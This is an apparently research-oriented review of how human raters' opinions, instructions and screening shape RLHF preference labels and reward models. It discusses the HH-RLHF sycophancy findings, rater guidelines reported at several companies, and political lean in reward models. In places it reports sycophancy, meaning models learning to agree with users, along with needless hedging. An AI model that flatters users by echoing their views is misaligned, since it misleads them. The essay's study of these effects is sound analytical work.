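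Groups can rate differently for reasons unrelated to opinion. Suppose younger raters like an informal style and also support rent caps more often than older raters do. If the answers in favour of caps happen to be more informal, younger raters will choose them more often even if they ignore the argument. The data would then look as if raters were favouring answers they agreed with. In safety ratings, a group may judge an answer more harshly because its members would suffer the harm, rather than because they disagree with the answer's point of view.

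The opposite mistake is also possible, because raters can strongly favor answers that match their own views even when groups barely differ. Suppose that 55% of older raters and 65% of younger raters support caps, and that everyone follows their own view 90% of the time. Older raters will then choose the answer for caps in 54% of comparisons and younger raters in 62%. If everyone follows their own view only 60% of the time, the figures are 51% and 53%, a difference that a small study would miss. If the same share of each age group supports caps, the difference is zero however often raters follow their own views.

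A better test would ask the raters for their opinions directly, preferably some time before they rate anything. The researcher would then show them neutral questions written by other people, each with two answers matched for quality and style, and compare how supporters and opponents rate the same pairs. If one answer is better, both sides will choose it more often, so comparing the two groups removes most of the effect of quality. In the rent example, supporters choose the answer favoring caps 90% of the time and opponents 10%. The 80-point gap equals 2a − 1, the self-agreement term in the formula for the pool's lean. People on one side may still share a taste in prose, which the researcher could check for by rewriting the same arguments in several styles.

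### What the agreement finding in HH-RLHF can show

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) provides the most direct evidence that raters reward agreement with the user, based on the HH-RLHF dataset. How this finding bears on whether raters' own opinions enter the model depends on who the user was.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic had each crowdworker write a message on any topic, read two replies, pick one and continue the conversation from there, making about four choices per conversation. The user was therefore also the rater, which is the author-coupled labelling that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy.

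A crowdworker may have picked the agreeing reply because it matched their own belief, because they enjoyed having the assistant agree with them, or because they think an assistant should support its user. The table shows which side each motive would favour if the person who wrote the conversation had said they supported rent caps.

| Who rates the answers | Self-agreement | Enjoys being agreed with | Thinks assistants should be supportive |
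|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | For caps | For caps | For caps |
| Someone else who supports caps | For caps | No lean | For caps |
| Someone else who opposes caps | Against caps | No lean | For caps |

All three motives lead the writer to the same choice, and HH-RLHF contains only writers' choices. The finding is therefore good evidence that these raters rewarded agreement, but it can't show how much of this was self-agreement. The case that matters for imprinting is when nobody in the conversation has taken a side, and only self-agreement would make the raters favour caps then.

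Crowdworkers may not always have believed what they wrote to the model. For the harmlessness half of the data, Anthropic asked them to draw out harmful replies and to mark the more harmful reply in each pair. Someone trying to provoke a model may well pretend to hold an opinion, so a reply that agrees with the opinion they stated could contradict what they actually believe.

Giving the same conversations to new raters whose opinions are on record would fill in the other two rows of the table. Opponents of caps are the most informative group, because self-agreement and a general liking for supportive answers would shift their ratings in opposite directions.

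### A study in which demographic groups rated alike

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found little difference between groups. They asked 550 people, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, what someone in an everyday dilemma should do. In one scenario, a manager whose team fears layoffs is just as frightened and wonders whether to admit it. Each of the 2,262 scenarios had two possible actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Ten raters per scenario chose the action they personally thought was better.

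English and American raters both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time and the assertive action 49% of the time. Men and women were within two percentage points of each other on all four traits. The larger gaps included those between English and American raters on emotion regulation (50% against 46%) and between raters aged 18 to 34 and older raters on empathy (47% against 41–42%). The age gap may be real, since the youngest group gave more than 1,000 ratings. But the average rater in the study gave about 42 ratings, so those ratings came from a much smaller number of people.

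This is evidence that changing the age, sex or nationality of a pool doesn't usually change its labels a great deal, at least between these two countries. It is weaker evidence about self-agreement, because the published breakdown has no political categories and the raters judged courses of action in personal dilemmas, not AI answers about public questions. The averages also cover hundreds of scenarios for each trait, so a group that favours empathy more than others at home and less at work would look the same as everyone else.

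In many scenarios the ten raters split almost evenly, even though the demographic averages were so close. Demographics apparently predicted individual choices poorly, which makes it even harder to infer a pool's opinions from a table like OpenAI's.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked 25 language models to recommend one option in each dilemma. Where the human raters were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. This resembles the near-unanimity that the theory predicts when a model is strongly optimized on labels from a divided pool. However, the 550 raters did not supply the training labels for these models, and the study did not compare models before and after tuning. Agreement across model families could also come from similar pretraining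 text.

### Raters without a settled opinion

Self-agreement requires the rater to have an opinion. To test whether raters have one, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale in 20% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100.

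The researchers then took 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given conflicting scores to the same answer, and classified them by hand. They judged that 25 involved content on which nobody could plausibly have a preference, such as a greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to have made up a judgment on the spot. When a user asked whether Kanye was a good role model and the model gave a neutral reply, the same rater scored it 87 once and 54 another time. The rater could have seen the reply as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

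Ratings like these would weaken imprinting but not necessarily eliminate it. Suppose that 40% of the raters in the rent example have no opinion and choose at random, while the rest behave as before. The answer favoring caps then wins about 60% of comparisons instead of 66%. The lean from 50% shrinks by 40%, the same as the share of raters who choose at random.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. This is why so many majority verdicts changed when the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. The scale may also contribute, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 will have a high average and little room to be inconsistent.

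PluriHarms is one of the few datasets here for which researchers tested raters' ideology. Neither ideology nor demographics explained much about which raters were inconsistent, so filtering out unreliable raters would probably not remove one political side. But the test measured only consistency, not whether conservatives and liberals reliably gave different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

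### Why a shared leaning survives averaging

Developers often try to improve labels by asking several people about the same pair and taking a majority vote. This works well against careless mistakes, because raters are unlikely to make the same one, but it also makes an opinion that most of the pool holds show more strongly in the labels. In the rent example, a single rater chooses the answer favoring caps 66% of the time. A majority of five raters chooses it 78% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more raters are added.

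Agreement between raters can also be a misleading measure of their quality. In a hypothetical case, the raters in two pools all follow their own opinions on rent caps 90% of the time. If one pool is evenly divided, two of its raters will agree on a pair of responses half the time. If 95% of the other pool supports caps, two of its raters will agree 76% of the time. A developer who selects for agreement would prefer the one-sided pool, although its raters are no more careful or impartial.

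Many raters can make the same error. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, because few of them checked the links. Asking five such workers instead of one would mostly repeat the error.

Raters' errors can also be correlated without always pointing in the same direction, for instance when everyone on a shift is equally tired. Adding raters then helps less than it would if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 raters is only about as precise as averaging nine independent ones. A persistent bias in one direction is worse, because averaging doesn't remove it even if the raters are independent.

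*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies this reasoning to raters under strain. It sets out five predictions and a plan for an audit but does not measure any change in what raters reward. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and less comes from people who compare ordinary answers. The statistical argument holds for any leaning that raters share, including a political one, but it can't establish that a particular pool of raters shares a leaning.

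A developer needs judgments from outside the rater pool to detect a leaning that the raters share. Anthropic compared its own researchers' judgments with the crowdworkers' on about 320 HH-RLHF examples and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the disagreement could come from personal judgment, but the figure doesn't separate opinion from taste or carelessness. Having a second pool with known and different opinions label the same pairs would be more informative, because a leaning that comes from the raters' beliefs should change when the raters do.

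## How instructions to raters change whose views are recorded

The same raters can produce labels with a different leaning if a developer changes the question. If the developer asks which answer better follows a set of rules, instead of which answer they prefer, raters are supposed to apply the rules rather than their own standards. Their labels then record the views of whoever wrote the rules, as the raters understand them.

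Instructions to raters change whose views are recorded only when they favor one of the answers. Suppose a company tells the raters in the rent example to prefer answers that oppose caps. If they comply 80% of the time and otherwise choose as before, the answer supporting caps wins 0.2 × 66%, or about 13%, of comparisons, although 70% of the raters support caps. The model would then absorb the company's opinion through the preference labels. If the company asks only for polite and accurate answers, and both answers qualify, the answer supporting caps still wins 66% of comparisons.

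### Three roles for raters

Developers rarely explain why a rater's choice should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under "evidence", raters supply information about a fact or a community's views. Under "authority", raters' choices count because they represent the public, even if the question has no correct answer. Each reason calls for a different way of collecting labels.

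| Role | Whom to recruit | Typical question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Usually error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this answer true, given what you know? | Usually error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Part of the result |
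| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to give this answer? | A dispute that needs a fair procedure |

Suppose a rater chooses the answer that favors rent caps because they support caps. Under extension, this is a mistake unless the designers support caps too. Under authority, the choice is legitimate, and the concern is whether supporters make up the same share of the rater pool as of the public. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the choice is useful only as one vote in a representative sample, or if the rater happens to be typical.

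The roles also call for different quality checks. Comparing raters' labels with the designers' own answers makes sense under extension, but it defeats the purpose of authority by removing raters who disagree with the people they are supposed to constrain. Coyne therefore considers a mixture of the two roles inconsistent. If the instructions don't specify a role, some raters may guess at company policy while others give their own view. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often agree so little, but the paper is a philosophical analysis and does not test the idea.

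For political controversy, Coyne recommends the authority role, arguing that reasonable people disagree and the decision affects the whole community. But a company has a reputational interest in what its model writes, and leaving decisions to raters may make it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. Representative recruitment also doesn't guarantee a balanced model. By the formulas for the rent example, a pool that supports caps by 55% to 45% would move an evenly split model to 69% in favor at β = 5.

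### InstructGPT's guidance and screening

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers write that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as well as their raters', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne classes the project as extension. Anthropic, by contrast, let the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence.

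In the instructions it published for the final evaluation of the model, OpenAI asked raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term with examples. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, a truthful answer should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness took priority over helpfulness. But when raters produced the training labels, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first.

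Neither ordering helps a rater choose between two answers about rent caps that are both accurate and courteous. For borderline cases, the published guidance told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgment. On a question like this, raters who follow the instructions rely on their own preferences.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Its developers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning an honest admission of uncertainty, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging as a result. They did not test this by retraining with different instructions. If they were right, the model learned a preference of the people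 who wrote the instructions through the labels of raters who may not have shared it.

OpenAI also chose its raters partly for agreement with the researchers. It tested candidates in four ways:

1. whether they flagged the same texts as sensitive, a category that included toxic, sexual, violent and political material;
2. whether they ranked model outputs in the same order as the researchers;
3. how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts;
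4. for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The company used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. It added the fourth because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group and wanted a team that could recognise offence in many areas.

Screening of this kind can narrow a pool's opinions even if nobody asks applicants about politics. Suppose applicants are evenly split on rent caps, the researchers support caps, and the screening test has 20 comparisons. Sixteen concern quality, and every applicant agrees with the researchers on each of these 80% of the time. The other four concern rent caps, and on each of these supporters agree with the researchers 90% of the time and opponents 10%. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 comparisons to pass, about 87% of supporters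 pass but only 23% of opponents. Supporters then make up 79% of those who pass. If only one of the 20 comparisons concerned rent caps, they would make up 54%.

The second figure may be closer to OpenAI's case, since few of its prompts asked for opinions. Screening on sensitive speech could have had more effect on opinions about what counts as offensive. But the screened raters agreed with each other less often (72.6% of the time) than a separate group hired from the same suppliers without screening (77.3%), so OpenAI's data don't show that the screened pool had become unusually uniform. Both groups also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, at similar rates.

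Another check gave a similar result. The researchers divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned carried over to other raters. However, all five groups had passed the same screening. The result also doesn't show how much the raters agreed on contested questions, which made up a small part of the data.

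### Asking raters what the average American thinks

A developer might try to remove raters' own opinions by asking them to report someone else's. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) compared raters' own answers with their predictions of other people's. They recruited 1,000 people through two crowdwork sites and showed each of them 20 pairs of social media comments, many of them toxic. The comments in a pair were alike except for the group they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. Raters decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, then predicted how the average American would answer.

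The researchers compared the odds that different groups would call unequal treatment "not unfair", controlling for the other traits in the table. An odds ratio of 1 means that a group had the same odds of giving this answer as the reference group, and a ratio below 1 means that its odds were lower.

| Raters compared | Own judgment | Average American's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 38 and over, against under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
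| LGBTQ+, against others | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |
| White, against non-White | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| Independents, against Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans, against Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school, against bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| No high school, against bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Men, against women | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |

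The second question, which asked raters to predict the average American's view, produced more statistically significant differences between groups than the first. If all raters had known that view, every figure in the last column would be close to 1. Individual answers did vary less on the second question, so changing the question reduced overall disagreement without removing the differences between groups.

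The age effect changed direction between the two questions. If 30% of younger raters had called unequal treatment "not unfair" under each question, the odds ratios imply that about 27% of older raters would have done so when giving their own view and 35% when giving the average American's. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction for the age effect from its table, but the effect reverses in both.) Older raters can't simply have been attributing their own views to everyone else. They seem to have had different beliefs about the public than younger raters did, which is another way the make-up of a pool can affect its labels.

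Some raters may still have used their own opinion as a guide. LGBTQ+ raters gave matching answers to the two questions 73% of the time, and raters over 67 did so 90% of the time. Answers would also match when raters really did agree with the public, and answering both questions about the same pair may have encouraged consistency. In the rent example, suppose 80% of raters on each side think the average person agrees with them and choose accordingly. A pool that supports caps by 70% to 30% would then pick the answer for caps in 62% of comparisons, and the developer might mistake this for a measurement of public opinion.

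Agis Lerner and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the average-American labels from different groups. On a shared test set, classifiers trained on labels from Democrats and from Republicans had the same accuracy, 60.8%, and those trained on labels from independents reached 59.9%. Age, race and gender made a statistically significant difference. However, two classifiers can predict the labels equally well and still lean in opposite directions. The study concerned comment moderation, so its odds ratios are not estimates of how people choose between AI answers.

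### Guidelines that journalists have reported

Since 2025, journalists have obtained instructions that companies gave to the people who rate or train their models. These documents are evidence of what companies asked for, but not of how raters responded or how the models changed.

The clearest political example comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its raters "tutors". Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, which drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, reported that sample prompts for its chatbot, Grok, included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. According to BusinessGhana's republication of the article, *Inside Grok's war on woke*, xAI told tutors in a training document to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company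 Behind Grok*, which credits Business Insider, adds that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

Some workers made claims that went beyond the documents, telling Business Insider that the training seemed to give priority to right-wing views and to filter out left-leaning tutors. If xAI did filter out those tutors, it was screening its raters by opinion far more directly than OpenAI had. But these were the workers' impressions, and xAI did not comment.

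The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the New York Times compared Grok's replies to 41 political questions over time. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by July 11, 2025, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues.

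The Decoder links these shifts to changes in the system prompt, so they should not be attributed to the tutors. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, such as a line telling Grok to be politically incorrect. A company can edit it in minutes without collecting any labels. The test therefore shows how easily a developer can change a model's expressed opinions by editing the prompt, but it doesn't show what effect the tutors' guidance had.

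9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises a POLITICO investigation that compared two versions of the instructions for about 200 workers at Apple's contractor TransPerfect in Barcelona. The version from March 2025 no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan, among other topics, to a list of sensitive subjects that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave more detail on handling questions about Donald Trump, but did not change how the model should ultimately behave towards him. Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach "completely false". TransPerfect said that it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Listing a topic as sensitive doesn't by itself favour either side, and the comparison did not measure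 the model's answers.

Willison (2025) quotes Reuters on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which sets out what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. Reuters reported that the rules had allowed "sensual" chats with children and false medical information. Many contractors would presumably have rejected such answers if Meta had asked for their own opinion, so labels that followed the standard would have misrepresented their views.

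The company that supplies the raters may also write rules for them. Futurism describes safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires contractors to help train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover topics including hate speech and medical advice. Where a supplier's guidelines cover something the developer's do not, the labels may partly reflect the supplier's judgment.

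### Written principles and an AI judge

A developer can also use AI feedback instead of human raters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write principles such as "Choose the response that is more respectful," and a judge model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that training on written principles is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate the principles but can't see why crowdworkers made their choices. This advantage is real but limited to the text of the principles. Readers may know that the judge model must prefer the more balanced answer, but not which of two answers on rent caps it will rate as more balanced. Coyne points out that the judge's interpretation of such words comes from its pretraining text. More specific principles may leave less to the judge.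 *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific ones gave finer control. It adds that researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows any particular principle.

Human raters can also influence the result indirectly. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The company acknowledged that earlier training on data related to human preferences had probably affected how the ranking model interpreted those rules. The opinions of earlier raters could therefore still affect the rankings even if no person rates the new answers.

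### Principles from a chosen public

If the principles determine whose views the labels record, it matters who writes them. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic researchers and their collaborators asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They chose the sample to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the 1,127 submissions to 275 by removing duplicate, irrelevant and hateful statements, among others.

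To choose among these statements, the researchers sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which requires roughly 85% agreement in both groups if they agree equally. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score only 0.475 and fail, even if a large majority of all participants supported it. This gives a sizeable minority something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

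The score also keeps out any position that divides the groups. A rule for or against rent caps would fail if one group opposed it, but a rule to present all sides could pass. The resulting constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own, but it did put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both used the same human labels for helpfulness, so any opinions in those labels could affect both models equally. On OpinionQA, a test based on US opinion surveys, using the public's constitution made no measurable difference to which political groups the model resembled most. Compared with the other model's answers, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, which the researchers attribute to more frequent refusals to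 give an opinion. The model trained on the public's constitution also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a separate test. The largest improvement was apparently on disability, which its constitution mentions explicitly.

Public input changed the model's behaviour, but on politics it mostly made the model less likely to take a position, as one would expect from principles that had to satisfy both groups. The experiment can't show what would happen if a public chose principles that took sides.

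For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about answers instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each prompt by their own preference. All participants could read English. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions about how best to respond, so the choices probably differed more in stance than ordinary training pairs do. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

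This comes close to asking both of the questions at the start of this section about the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. On those subjects, it apparently matters more whether a developer asks raters which answer they prefer or which one follows the rules. Some of the disagreement could come from the model misreading the Model Spec, which OpenAI says leaves room for interpretation.

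OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and turned them into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence, but the company kept the authority. OpenAI did not go back to participants to check that the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it did not report measuring whether its models' opinions changed. In a later post, OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset in which participants wrote what an answer to each prompt should do or avoid. Researchers could use these statements to check whether a person chose an answer for its stance or its style.

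## What preference datasets and reward models favour

Few preference datasets record why a rater chose an answer, so researchers usually look for features that are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They can also give answers to a trained reward model and see which score higher. Reward models are easier to test because researchers can give them new answers on topics such as rent caps or abortion, but their scores may reflect more than the raters' choices.

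### What separates chosen answers from rejected ones

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted three datasets by the human value each example expressed. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, giving each one of seven values, such as "Wisdom/Knowledge" or "Justice, Human & Animal Rights". They trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort all three datasets. It was right in 84% of the 500 cases they checked. The classifier put about two thirds of HH-RLHF under knowledge or information seeking and less than 2% under justice and rights.

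The chosen and rejected versions of the conversations had almost identical values. Knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen versions and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both. The method was unlikely to detect a preference for any of the seven values, so these figures don't show that raters had none. The category seems to depend mostly on the user's request, which makes the audit better evidence of what people asked about than of what raters preferred. For example, the researchers filed a question about buying a slave under justice and rights, although the assistant only asked whether the user was sure. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) of each conversation. Since the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical up to the last reply, it may often have read the same text for both.

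Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared the two answers in each pair. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks these differences down into recurring features. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held constant. They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding.

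| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
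| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The PRISM results come closest to the rent example, because PRISM encouraged raters to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. These raters tended to reject both answers that took a firm stand and answers that declined to engage. They may like balance, but a divided pool could produce the same result if each side likes its own view best and a balanced answer second best, as in the earlier Borda count example. The analysis groups firm opinions from all sides together, so it can't show whether raters accepted the ones they agreed with.

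The sustainability result shows how a model could learn an opinion that its raters don't hold. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised eco-friendly options lost far more often than others, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that raters had rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to give low scores to environmental arguments in general, including in answers to questions about environmental policy. The tuned model would then lean against environmentalism because raters had penalised irrelevant answers.

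Community Alignment also records which rater gave each label, so the researchers could measure how much raters differed. They disagreed most over whether an answer should use paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The effects of some other features varied with the raters' politics, country or gender. If raters mainly chose answers that agreed with their own opinions, one would expect them to differ most over features that express a view. Their opinions could still matter a lot on the few prompts about contested questions, since those prompts have little effect on an average over the whole dataset.

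### Opinions that raters never get to choose

A rater comparing two answers can't choose a view that neither contains. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people, from representative samples in five countries, with the answers of 21 language models. The people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' answers. Because candidate answers are so similar, the usual ways of collecting preference data fail to capture much of this variety.

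Suppose a model supports rent caps in 95% of its answers. Two answers drawn independently will take opposite sides only 9.5% of the time. If raters see four answers instead, at least one will oppose caps about 19% of the time. In theory, the rarity of mixed pairs doesn't change the reward gap. If raters choose the answer for caps in 66% of those pairs, the gap is still 0.66. In practice, the reward model has few examples from which to learn that gap, and features that vary in every pair, such as length or formatting, may have more influence. A position that the model never takes, such as abolishing all rent regulation, gets no labels.

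Collecting answers from more models doesn't necessarily make the answers differ more in values. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment. As in PRISM, the answers differ little in values in two widely used datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback (which has labels from GPT-4 instead of human raters).

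More varied answers also give raters more opportunity to favour the ones they agree with, so it matters more who the raters are. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, to generate about 500,000 synthetic preference examples for 20 of them. This replaces raters' opinions with those of nationally representative samples, although a language model still has to turn the survey answers into realistic text.

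### How reward models score political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models, one from the RAFT project, one from OpenAssistant, and UltraRM-13b, on 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic for each pair, with instructions to keep them similar in style and length. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The lean was stronger in the larger models and strongest in UltraRM-13b, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

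The researchers then estimated the lean on each topic, and did the same for a second set of reward models that they had trained only to tell true statements from false ones. In the table, a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. Each figure is the sum of the study's estimates for the topic and for the overall lean. The two columns use different reward scales, so only their signs and the order of topics are comparable.

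| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The preference-trained models leaned right on only one of the study's 15 named topics, taxation, and that lean is small compared with its statistical uncertainty. Left-leaning raters would not obviously produce this pattern, since people on the left usually have views on tax as well as on climate. But the study had no data on the raters' opinions on these topics, so the raters may have leaned left on most of them and been divided on tax.

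Tone may explain part of the lean. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement describes investment in clean energy as a source of jobs and a more sustainable future, while the right-leaning one criticises subsidies for distorting the market and wasting taxpayers' money. A reward model that had learned only to favour optimistic answers, which the raters in Community Alignment preferred, would score the first statement higher. Other pairs are better matched in tone. One, for example, contrasts more regulation to protect consumers and the environment with less regulation to promote innovation and growth. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out a systematic difference in style.

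The left lean of the reward models trained on truthfulness is harder to explain by the raters' politics. Their training examples paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so nobody had to choose between political opinions. The researchers used four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. They removed the political material they could find, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the others, and then trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models gave left-leaning statements higher average scores.

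The left-leaning statements may have been more accurate. This is plausible for climate change, but these models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where many disagreements are about values, and leaned right on the death penalty. Another possible explanation is that false statements and right-leaning statements shared words such as "not". To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models but not on the other three datasets, so wording may explain the result only for those facts.

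A third possibility is that the base model had already learned to associate left-leaning statements with reliable text, and training on truthfulness strengthened the association. Reversing the labels, so that the false answer is always preferred, would help to test this. If the lean also reversed, it probably came from an association with truth, but if the models still leaned left, it more likely came from the base model itself. Fulay and colleagues did not run this test and leave the cause open.

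The result means that a left lean in a reward model trained on human preferences is not enough to infer that its raters lean left, because raters of any political persuasion might produce a similar lean if they usually chose the more accurate answer.

### A survey test with a different result

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. The models best matched people from the South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who supported neither major party were also among the closer matches. The rankings of groups were largely similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

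This seems to conflict with the left-leaning scores in the other study, but the two studies share only one reward model, UltraRM-13b. Its two results can both be correct because the tests measure different things. Both studies also used an OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, but Fulay and colleagues tested the second version of the large model, while Elle tested the base-size one.

Fulay and colleagues measured which side received higher scores. Elle converted the scores for each survey answer into probabilities and measured how close these were to each group's answers. Suppose a reward model gives 55% to supporting rent caps and 45% to opposing them. In one group, 90% of people support caps, and in another only 40% do. The model is 35 percentage points from the first group and 15 from the second. By Fulay and colleagues' measure, the model favours caps, but by Elle's it is closer to the group that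 mostly opposes them.

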